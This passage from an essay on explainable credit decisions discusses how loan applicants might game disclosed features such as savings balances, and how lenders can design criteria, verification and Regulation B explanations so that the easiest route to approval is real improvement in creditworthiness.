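The example also assumes that presenting more savings never makes anyone a safer borrower. That's true if the applicant borrows the extra money for two weeks. But an applicant who reaches the same $5,000 by spending less for a few months and saving another $400 becomes more likely to repay, because the savings are a real cushion against an unexpected bill.

Explaining the decision was a mistake in the first case but a success in the second. So a lender should try to make real improvement the easiest way to get approved, rather than try to stop applicants from changing their features.

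A lender could, for example, use the average balance over six months instead of the balance on one day. Borrowing $400 for 13 two-week periods would cost $520, far more than the $200 that approval is worth to the applicant. Gaming the threshold would be worthwhile only for applicants less than about $154 short of it. The lender could then lower the threshold back to about $5,000 and publish it, and people with $5,500 would no longer have to pay to prove that they qualify.

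If a model uses features that the lender can verify and that really affect repayment, an applicant who follows the advice becomes a better borrower, so the lender should want that applicant to know what to change. This is the best reply to the worry that explanations invite manipulation. I think it is mostly right, but it requires a lot from the lender.

 

Verification can catch a forged bank balance, but it isn't enough on its own. In the savings example, the bank statement is genuine, so checking it wouldn't reveal that the money was borrowed. Repaying a card with a new loan causes a similar problem if the loan hasn't yet appeared on the applicant's credit report.

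It is also hard to tell which features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt show that designing a rule that encourages real improvement requires working out cause and effect. Past loan records can show that people with savings default less often, but a lender can't easily tell from them whether saving more would make a particular person less likely to default, or whether careful people simply tend both to save and to repay.

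Dropping the features that are easy to game can make a model less accurate. Spelling and shopping habits may predict default quite well until applicants find out that they count. A lender can't keep such features in the model and leave them out of its explanations, because Regulation B requires it to give the principal reasons for a refusal. If a principal reason is "too few purchases at grocery shops", an applicant can quickly change that without becoming any safer to lend to.

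Some features are safe to reveal only because applicants can't act on them. An applicant can't quickly lengthen a credit history, so naming it as a reason does little to help anyone manipulate the system, but the applicant can only wait for it to improve.
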